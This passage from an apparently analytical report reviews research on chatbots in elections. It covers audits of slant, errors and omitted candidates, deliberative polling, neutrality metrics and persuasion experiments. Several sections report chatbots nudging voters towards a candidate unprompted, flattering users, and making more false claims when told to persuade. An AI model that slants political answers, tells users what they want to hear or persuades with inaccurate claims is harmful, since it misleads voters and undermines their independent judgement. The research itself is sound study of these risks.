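OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, and in the Princeton audit ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone. But the two studies also used different prompts, and the Princeton questions did not forbid a balanced reply. A ChatGPT user could type Convovo's prompt word for word, and the new Model Spec allows the model to take a side when asked. Together, the studies suggest that a chatbot may endorse a candidate if the user won't accept a neutral answer, but they don't show how often ChatGPT itself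 does so.

### Errors, omissions and partisan sources

An even-handed answer can still mislead a voter if its facts are wrong. In States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions about registration, deadlines, polling places and candidates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. The researchers found no factual errors when they tested again in January and February 2026.

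Yet McQue reported in November that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The Washington Post had asked six chatbots for voter guides in October. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, the Post found that some answers invented races or misidentified candidates. Writing a full voter guide is much harder than answering a question about a deadline, and the second round of the States United study covered only three states. Chatbots have probably become more accurate on simple voting questions while still making mistakes on longer requests.

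States United also counted omissions separately from errors. In the second round, ChatGPT left at least one declared candidate off its list in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. The crowded field in Arizona accounted for much of this. Even if every name on such a list is correct, the answer presents no case for a missing candidate, and the voter can't tell from the list that anyone is missing. A briefing that leaves out a policy no prominent politician supports has the same weakness, except that these candidates were officially in the race.

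The choice of sources can also tilt an answer. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Convovo study, Grok's search results often included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. In the States United study, ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for questions about candidates and mentioned a state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses overall. Wikipedia's pages on candidates can be out of date during an election, though it is not a partisan source.

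Citing a partisan source can be appropriate, because a balanced briefing needs each side's strongest arguments and a campaign group may be the best place to find them. It is a fault when the answer presents one camp's claims as neutral information or draws only on that camp's sources.

### Public rules and private answers

A briefing is a single public text that advisers vet once. AI companies publish only the rules behind their chatbots' answers. OpenAI invites people to complain about its rules, the Model Spec, but the answers themselves are private and vary with the user's history, vocabulary and persistence. Nobody can vet them all, so an audit has to estimate their quality from a sample.

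Such an estimate can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, while the States United researchers were still collecting data, Google's AI search began replacing its written summaries of election questions with lists of links. The summaries had mentioned an official state election site in 55.6% of cases, but the responses that contained only links never did. A company can change its chatbot at any time, even the day before an election, whereas a poll's organisers would not normally change the briefing halfway through the weekend.

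One advantage of audits over the vetting of briefings is that they can quantify slant. The Houston advisers approved a text that contradicted itself about unemployment, and nobody measured whether its arguments for one side were stronger than those for the other. Researchers could score printed briefings with the same methods they use on chatbots.

An audit measures a chatbot's answers, not their effect on opinion. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues state that they did not test how the shifting answers affect users, and the preliminary Princeton results cover only ChatGPT's text. A tilt of a tenth of a standard deviation might change nobody's mind, or its effect might add up over months of conversation. An answer that leaves out a candidate could lose that candidate a vote even if both judges rated its slant at zero.

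## What people accept as a fair answer from a chatbot

Auditors can measure how far an answer tilts without learning whether citizens on both sides would accept it as fair. No advisory board vets chatbots' answers, but researchers can show samples to thousands of people who disagree about an issue, or ask citizens which rules chatbots should follow.

### A Deliberative Poll about chatbots

Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online for the Meta Community Forum, a Deliberative Poll on how chatbots should deal with their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares them with a control group of 1,108 people who only answered questionnaires. The controls had also expressed interest in taking part, which makes the comparison fairer. But only 39% of the people invited to the Forum came,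 so the participants may still have been more interested than the controls.

Ten proposals concerned where a chatbot should get its material. Three were about sources. After the weekend, majorities in every country wanted chatbots to draw on peer-reviewed science or major press outlets, on global authorities such as the World Health Organization, and on organisations in the user's own country. The other seven were about perspectives, and the table shows the percentage in favour of five of these before and after the weekend.

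| A chatbot should draw on | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organisations, even if local or national perspectives conflict with theirs | 70.0, 62.4 | 64.5, 62.7 | 47.1, 55.1 | 52.0, 54.8 |
| The user's national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 53.5, 43.7 | 28.3, 30.0 | 34.5, 34.4 | 35.3, 38.7 |
| The user's national organisations, unless their perspectives conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 53.4, 61.3 | 57.5, 70.4 | 59.5, 68.1 | 51.4, 62.4 |
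| The country that created the chatbot | 72.4, 77.4 | 41.4, 51.4 | 38.7, 47.9 | 44.6, 57.7 |
| Local media and national guidance, even if these contradict the chatbot maker's values | 66.6, 62.3 | 67.5, 71.2 | 68.8, 75.2 | 58.3, 64.0 |

Participants did not want chatbots to represent every view. By the end, more than 60% in each country supported using national organisations' perspectives with the human rights condition, and fewer than half supported using them without it. Even-handedness also needs a cut-off, since it covers only the main sides of a question. But a human rights cut-off would be hard to apply to disputes such as abortion, where both sides appeal to human rights.

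Many of these shifts look doubtful when compared with the control group. In 40 comparisons, covering ten proposals in each of four countries, participants' average ratings moved significantly differently from the controls' in only seven. Chance alone would produce about two. The largest effect was in Germany, where support for using national sources rose by one point relative to the control group on a scale from 0 to 10. Slightly more than half of that point came from a fall in support among the controls, who had started out more favourable than the participants.

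The evidence is stronger on personalisation. American participants' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell from 5.1 to 4.2, and in three of the four countries participants turned against the idea significantly more than controls did. By the end, between 78% and 88% favoured a version that required chatbots to inform users and let them see and delete their history. ChatGPT partly meets that demand by letting users switch its memory off. But OpenAI advises that the model should use information about the user silently or naturally where possible, so a voter might not realise that this information had affected a particular answer.

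Six of the seven Forum proposals on perspectives had the chatbot "provide the tradeoffs" on a topic, and differed only in whose perspectives it should use. Participants could not choose a chatbot that recommends a side, so the majorities in the table do not show that they preferred balance to advice.

Meta also had a stake in the exercise because it makes the Llama models. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to run the Forum, names Meta as the sponsor. Meta chose the four countries and worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Writing for Meta, Broxmeyer (2024) says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, but a sponsor can influence the results through the poll's agenda without altering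 the data. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 50% to 54% in the United States. That result is favourable to Meta, though participants may have come to that view by learning more.

### Neutrality as approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge actual answers. It applies Stray's 2025 proposal that people on each side of an issue should decide whether an answer is neutral.

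They define neutrality in two steps. First, discard every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. Then, among the answers that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. If *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) are the two sides' approval of an answer *y*, and *P* is the set of unbeaten answers, then

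neutral answer = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, over all *y* in *P*,

where "arg min" means the answer for which the gap is smallest. Stray and colleagues call this point maximum equal approval.

Suppose a chatbot could give four answers to a question about gun control, and each side rates them from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap | Beaten by another answer? |
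|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | No |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | No |
| C | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 | No |
| D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | Yes, by B |

Answer D has no gap, but both sides prefer B, so D drops out at the first step. B then has the smallest gap of the remaining three and counts as the neutral answer. Without the first step, a chatbot could qualify as neutral by refusing to answer, as long as both sides disliked the refusal equally.

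Stray and colleagues base the definition partly on research on mediation, where a neutral party is useful because both sides trust it. They would rather opponents share one source of information than each trust a different one. They also appeal to John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing which side they will be on.

However, requiring equal approval can lower one side's approval by more than it raises the other's. Suppose one answer scored 0.90 with one side and 0.70 with the other, while a second scored 0.71 with both. Neither answer would score higher with both sides, but the second would count as neutral, even though it scored 0.19 lower with one side and only 0.01 higher with the other. Stray and colleagues allow for other ways of balancing the sides, such as making approval proportional to their size, but their study uses equal approval.

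### How people rated the answers

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, deportation and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all adapted from posts on Reddit. Some questions were neutral, and others, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", were loaded towards one side.

Each question got eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were default answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for each side, and a balanced one that condensed both arguments into paragraphs of equal length and closed with the trade-offs. The researchers varied which side came first in the balanced answers.

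The 7,434 participants were Americans recruited online. Each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. Stray and colleagues defined the sides by these positions, not by party, which matters because most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions. The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

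| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Each side's approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for one-sided answers that agreed with the rater. This suggests that most partisans would not much mind a chatbot that kept giving them the other side's case. Balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no model's default answers did so on more than three.

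The liberal side liked the default answers more than the conservative side did for every model except Grok. Grok's scores show why the first step of the definition is needed. Its average gap was as small as the balanced answers' gap, but both sides liked its answers less, and on 19 of the 20 issues at least one other type of answer beat them. The small average gap also hides slants in opposite directions. Liberals liked Grok's answers more on abortion and a universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. An opposite slant on abortion doesn't make Grok's answer fairer for a user who asks only about deportation.

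People liked balanced answers much less on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. People also rated answers to loaded questions lower than answers to neutral ones.

These scores are modest in absolute terms. On this scale, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so even the balanced answers averaged slightly below "agree". Stray and colleagues report that on every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. They describe this as high approval, but "mildly favourable" would be more accurate.

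### Perceived slant and missing views

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judge whether an answer leaned towards the Democrats or the Republicans. The Polarization Research Lab reports in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) that supporters of both parties saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

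Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans. This agrees with the later finding that conservatives approved of GPT-5.4's balanced answers more than its default ones. Both results suggest that companies could make answers more acceptable to conservatives just by changing the instructions. But a refusal or an empty generality may also seem to favour neither party, so a low slant rating does not mean that an answer is good.

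An answer can also seem neutral while leaving out views that many people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured these omissions with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. Participants wrote down their own views and voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to sort them into groups with similar opinions. Each person also rated how well each model's answer represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. A view counts as covered if the group holding it gives an average rating of at least 4. The score for one answer is

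coverage = number of views covered / number of views found.

The researchers found six views on gun control. In their example, an answer that represents only people who want stricter laws and people with a mixed position covers two of the six views and scores 0.33. Weighting each view by how many people hold it raises the score to about 0.66, because 61% of participants wanted stricter laws.

The eight models averaged 0.39, or 0.48 with weighting. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52 with weighting, higher than most of the models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, making the threshold of 4 harder to reach. Companies have since replaced most of the models, but the result is still a warning that an answer can mention several views without its readers feeling represented.

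Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with better coverage tended to get worse ratings for slant in the Westwood study (a correlation of −0.41). They take this as evidence that neutrality and coverage differ. The distinction is sound, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about a third of the time.

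Maximum equal approval and coverage can favour different answers. Someone who wants gun owners licensed but no weapons banned may find neither paragraph of a two-sided answer convincing. A third paragraph would improve coverage if that person's group felt represented, but it would lengthen the answer and might lower the other groups' approval. A briefing avoids some of this difficulty by giving arguments on specific proposals, since a person can support licensing and oppose a ban.

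Each measure also depends on someone deciding which views to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a coverage score depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. Stray and colleagues took their two sides from standard survey questions, so their study did not represent opinions that pollsters never ask about.

### Approval, accuracy and flattery

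People's ratings of fairness depend partly on whether they agree with the answer. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study rated one-sided answers that matched their views at least as fair, on average, as balanced ones. One person's judgement that an answer is fair is therefore weak evidence that it is. The evidence is stronger when people on both sides judge the answer fair, because a one-sided answer is unlikely to match both sides' views.

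Participants' written comments, which an AI model sorted by the reasons given, are consistent with this. Of the comments on one-sided answers that people liked, 26% praised accuracy, compared with 13% for balanced answers, even though the balanced answers contained much the same claims because GPT-5.4 had made them by condensing the one-sided ones. Part of the difference may arise because balanced answers gave people other things to praise. Claims may also seem more accurate when an answer includes no opposing arguments.

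Disagreement can distort ratings too. Psychologists have found that people with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which they call the hostile media effect. Only about 4% of the balanced answers got very low ratings, but 45% of the comments on those answers called them one-sided or unbalanced, even though each answer gave both sides equal space.

Maximum equal approval could reward false balance on a settled factual question. Most people would approve of an answer that says vaccines don't cause autism, while those who believe they do would probably reject it. An answer giving both claims equal space might narrow the gap in approval between the two groups, and would then count as more neutral. Stray and colleagues studied only questions of value, so their results do not show whether this would happen. They expect people to object to misleading arguments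 from the other side, which would push chatbots towards accuracy. That is plausible for falsehoods that opponents recognise, but nobody would object to an error that neither side notices.

Personalisation creates a different problem, because the definition assumes that both sides rate the same text. Suppose a chatbot guessed each user's position and gave conservatives the conservative argument and liberals the liberal one. On the study's averages, it would score 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, which is almost no gap and higher than the balanced answers scored with either side. A company that relied on its own users' ratings could mistake this sycophancy for neutrality. The risk is realistic, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views when they had information about the user's beliefs. To guard against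 this, a company would have to show each answer to people on the other side as well as to the user who asked.

High ratings from both sides also don't show whether an answer changed anyone's mind, because participants gave their position on each issue before reading the answer and were not asked again. Stray and colleagues think a neutral answer can change opinions. They argue that a chatbot designed never to persuade anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's view.

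## Experiments on chatbots that inform or persuade voters

Researchers have tested whether chatbots change people's minds by letting voters talk to one and then measuring their knowledge, opinions and voting intentions. The results depend heavily on the chatbot's instructions. Researchers told some chatbots to answer from official documents, gave some no instruction to take a side, and told others to move people towards the middle or towards a particular candidate.

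### Answering from fixed sources

A source-grounded chatbot is the kind most like a briefing because it answers from a fixed set of documents. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built one from California's official voter guide for November 2024 and describe it in *BallotBot*. For each ballot measure, the guide prints an impartial analysis, the arguments of supporters and opponents, and their rebuttals. The guide is 144 pages long, and 29% of the study participants who had received it said they read only a few pages.

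The researchers recruited 1,463 Californians that October and assigned each person one measure, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half used BallotBot to answer quiz questions about the measure, and the other half used a digital copy of the guide. BallotBot users were 18% more accurate on in-depth questions, which required reading further into the guide, and answered them 10% faster. They did no better on basic questions. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

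A week later everyone took a similar quiz without BallotBot or the guide, and the two groups scored the same. The first quiz was open-book, so BallotBot may have helped people find answers without teaching them any more than the guide did.

Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. The control group also read balanced information, so this result doesn't show whether such information changes votes. If the guide and the chatbot had each persuaded one person in 20 to vote yes, the difference between the groups would have been zero. The estimates are also imprecise, and at most suggest that turning a balanced text into a chatbot does not have a very large effect on votes.

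The experiment is also relevant to rational ignorance. When participants could look into an aspect of the measure that mattered to them, BallotBot users spent 80% longer on it. They were also 73% more likely to explore other measures. But the chatbot made finding out more seem less burdensome only for people who started with little knowledge, and only if the researchers had told them how well they did on the quiz.

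Another team built a chatbot on data from Ballotpedia and tested it during the 2024 campaign with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used whatever source of election information it preferred. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that chatbot users became more likely to say they would vote, became less hostile to the other party, and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) adds that users rated the information as unbiased.

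The closer match between people's policy views and their chosen candidates is the most interesting of these results, because it suggests that informing people can affect their choice. If they switched to a candidate who agreed with them, that is one of the most defensible kinds of influence. But the match can also improve because people adjust their policy views to fit a candidate they already like. Stanford Impact Labs, which backs the project, gives no effect sizes in its summary, so it is hard to say how much these results matter.

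Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues tested a chatbot that explains party positions using platforms, speeches and voter guides. Their three experiments involved nearly 2,900 people under 35 with no party affiliation. According to Macdonald (2026), knowledge of party positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues a participant cared about and by about four points on others. Party preference and voting intention hardly changed. The preprint's title contains the claim that such chatbots "do not change party evaluations", but the abstract of *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) uses the more cautious phrase "weaker effects".

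Sevi suggests that young Americans may have learned what the parties stood for and still not wanted to join either, because US politics is so polarised. The kind of information people receive may also matter. Ordinary voting advice applications calculate which party best fits a user's views. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* reports that using one during the 2024 British election shifted party preferences in line with the advice. Telling people which party suits them may therefore have more effect than describing the parties, although British voters also have more parties to move between than Americans do.

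### Chatbots compared with internet search

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise look the question up online. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with online search. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 1,147 British residents to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

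Doing research with either tool made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, by nearly the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. The effects are less certain to be equal than the paper's title suggests, because the uncertainty around the difference is wider than the range the researchers had set in advance as negligible. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey also found broadly similar learning from ChatGPT and Google in two US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety.

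After researching a topic, participants also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was again nearly the same with either tool, so it was not peculiar to chatbots. The facts in the study may have favoured progressive positions, or both chatbots and websites may lean that way. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that average opinion can move when nobody has tried to move it. The Tanzanian video, by contrast, did not change average opinion. Participants in the British study were actively looking for information, and the researchers questioned them straight afterwards.

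In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told some versions of GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and left others with default instructions. They found no difference in the effect on beliefs, but this is weak evidence that such instructions are harmless, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. If it pushed half of its users towards a false claim and half away from it, the average belief would not change, however well it persuaded them. The sycophantic version's effects could also have cancelled out, if it confirmed the views of both believers and doubters.

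### When nobody asked for persuasion

Before the 2024 US presidential election, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had 695 registered voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The researchers told the models to talk about the candidates' policies but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation.

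Average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among people who had started at exactly 50. Biden supporters stayed at 93.1, which left little room for an increase. If everyone above 50 points for a candidate is counted as that candidate's voter, Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This change came from just 36 people who switched categories, including 16 who moved from undecided to Biden and two who moved from undecided to Trump, though a swing of that size would be large in a real election.

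Another 240 people wrote down their thoughts on the candidates without using a chatbot. Potter and colleagues compared each model's users with this group to check that the shift did not come just from thinking about politics. They recruited most of this group on different days from the chatbot users, so the comparison was not fully randomised, though the two groups had similar characteristics.

All three models in the experiment favoured Biden in conversation, and in a separate test, 16 of 18 models chose him every time the researchers made them vote. This slant could explain the experiment's effect, although the most slanted model did not have the largest effect.

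| Model, from most to least slanted towards Biden | Trump supporters' points for Biden, before and after | Effect on all users compared with the writing group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.8, 7.6 | +1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.1, 12.6 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2, 11.5 | +2.3 |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Still, some Trump supporters complained that the chatbot sounded like a Democrat, while one who moved a little towards Biden praised it for not being biased. A mild slant may therefore influence opponents more than an obvious one, because they don't see a reason to resist it. Among undecided voters, by contrast, those who got more pro-Biden answers moved further towards him. Accurate information could also explain part of the effect. Users' views of Trump improved slightly, though less than their views of Biden.

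In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) come closer to comparing chatbots that take sides with one left unmodified. They randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or unmodified version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their plan after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Users who recognised that their chatbot was biased were influenced about as much as those who did not.

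The other task concerned obscure topics such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. On the topics that liberals usually support, the unmodified chatbot also moved supporters of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people lack firm party positions on such topics. People of either party may also tend to like a wildlife law when they hear a plain description of it. A shift in opinion after a neutral answer or a briefing does not by itself prove slant.

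### Steering people towards the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could make people's political views more moderate. The first experiment, in December 2024, asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter told one chatbot to move people to 4, which meant keeping support at its current level, and gave it arguments to use on each side. After a six-minute conversation, polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower than in a control group, and a significant difference remained a month later.

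Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. The 20-point difference is therefore between a chatbot that moderates and one that flatters. It is unknown how far the moderating chatbot would have moved people compared with an even-handed answer or no conversation.

The second experiment, on cutting immigration, replaced the flattering chatbot with two other treatments. Some participants chatted with a person from the opposite side who earned a dollar for moving them towards the midpoint. Others read the fixed list of arguments that the human persuaders could use. All three treatments reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points, with no significant differences between them. There was no untreated group, and Walter had excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement may have occurred only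 because extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people are asked again.

The fixed list is the treatment most like a balanced briefing, because it contained arguments aimed at both camps. It did as well as a chatbot, which is a point in favour of print, but its purpose was different. A briefing is meant to help readers weigh the arguments, whatever they conclude. Walter aimed from the start to move people to the midpoint of the scale, which is itself a position. Someone who weighs the case for Ukraine carefully may have good reason to end up at 2 or at 7. The size of the effect is not enough to determine whether steering people to a midpoint they did not ask for is manipulation.

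People can become less hostile to the other party without moderating their policy views. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, gave GPT-4.1 a party identity and a stance and had it talk to 1,983 Americans. The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties shrank most when a chatbot playing a supporter of the other party agreed with them. This reduced the gap by 11% of its initial size compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Participants' policy positions did not detectably change, even when the chatbot argued against them. Most of the effects had disappeared after a month. The friendlier feelings that the Ballotpedia chatbot produced might fade too.

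### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In the largest experiments, the chatbot argued for one side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), it argued for a candidate in a national election. The US experiment ran in late August and early September 2024 and involved 2,306 people, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Each participant talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

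A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that this was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also covers a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and had agreed to talk to it, which campaigns would have to get voters to do too.

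In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In the last of their three experiments, the leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. These shifts are well above the US result for Harris and Trump, probably because most people have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a particular policy.

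The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbots were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Lin and colleagues also found facts and policy arguments more persuasive than talk about the candidates' personalities.

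Under the instruction to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 under other instructions. Comparing the strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This has an awkward implication for even-handed answers. Suppose that an answer gives 12 specific facts in favour of a policy and only seven against it. If the same rate applied to both sides, the answer would move readers by

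0.3 × (12 − 7) = 1.5 points

towards the policy, even if both paragraphs were equally long and polite. An auditor who checked only length and tone would miss the tilt.

The calculation is only illustrative, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, and a strategy that produces more facts may differ in other ways too. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out more generally that random assignment shows the effect of being given a particular chatbot, not the effect of what it wrote. For example, a hostile user and a patient one will get different conversations from the same chatbot.

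The instructions and training that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found this by checking 466,769 claims, using an AI model and professional fact-checkers. David Rand, who co-wrote both this study and the one on elections, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing factual claims may run out of accurate ones, which would explain the drop in accuracy without implying that the false claims persuaded people.

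In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia. This is a problem for even-handed answers. If a model supports one side with sound evidence and the other with mistakes, a reader who checks the facts will think the second side has no better arguments.

Conversation seems to add to a chatbot's persuasive effect. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through its own 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Walter found no such advantage, but the text in that experiment contained the whole list of arguments and was aimed at a middle position. On present evidence, a slanted chatbot could well do more harm than an equally slanted leaflet.

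### How a reputation for neutrality affects persuasion

People may listen to chatbots partly because they think chatbots are neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits make a country poorer. GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it while remaining truthful. Some participants first saw a warning that the model had learned from sources biased against their party, and a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other side.

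Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with it. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued more, which fits the bias in judging arguments that Taber and Lodge described.

This gives companies a practical reason to be even-handed, since a chatbot that half the country distrusts will be worse at correcting voters' mistaken beliefs. But trust would also help a chatbot spread its own mistakes. A company that earned a reputation for balance and then let its answers get worse could mislead people more easily than one they already distrusted.

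Deciding what counts as a mistake can also be hard. One of the six misconceptions in the study concerned the benefits of rent control. Most economists are sceptical of those benefits, but Californians were voting on rent control in 2024, and their official voter guide gave the arguments on both sides. An even-handed chatbot would report what economists think about the effects on housing supply and let voters decide how much weight to give the interests of sitting tenants.

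### The comparison nobody has made

A company choosing between an even-handed chatbot and the alternatives would want an experiment that randomly gives people balanced, default or one-sided answers to the same questions, but none of these studies does that. Fisher and colleagues compared one-sided chatbots with a default one, but did not instruct any chatbot to give both sides. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compares a balanced chatbot with one that opposes the user and one that agrees with the user, in an experiment on whether economic growth can help the environment. The experiment had no default chatbot, and participants later discussed the issue with someone else, so it is partly a study of how to prepare people for conversation.

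Comparing results across experiments is a poor way to isolate the effect of balance. Chatbots that answered from official documents had little visible effect on votes, and chatbots told to persuade moved opinions substantially, but the first group was often tested against other good information and the second against none. The experiments also measured different things. A difference between two studies' results could therefore come from the control group or the question asked and have little to do with balance.

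The models tested are also out of date. BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, the British comparison with search used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral, and the newest models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers slightly later models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which were tested in August 2025. By September 2026, ISD was auditing GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), and companies have released stronger models since.

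Potter and colleagues' result is probably the least likely to still hold, because it may depend on the slant of three models from 2024, and companies have since worked on political bias. The findings on persuasion are more likely to hold. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A new model's persuasiveness will depend a good deal on what its maker trains it to do.

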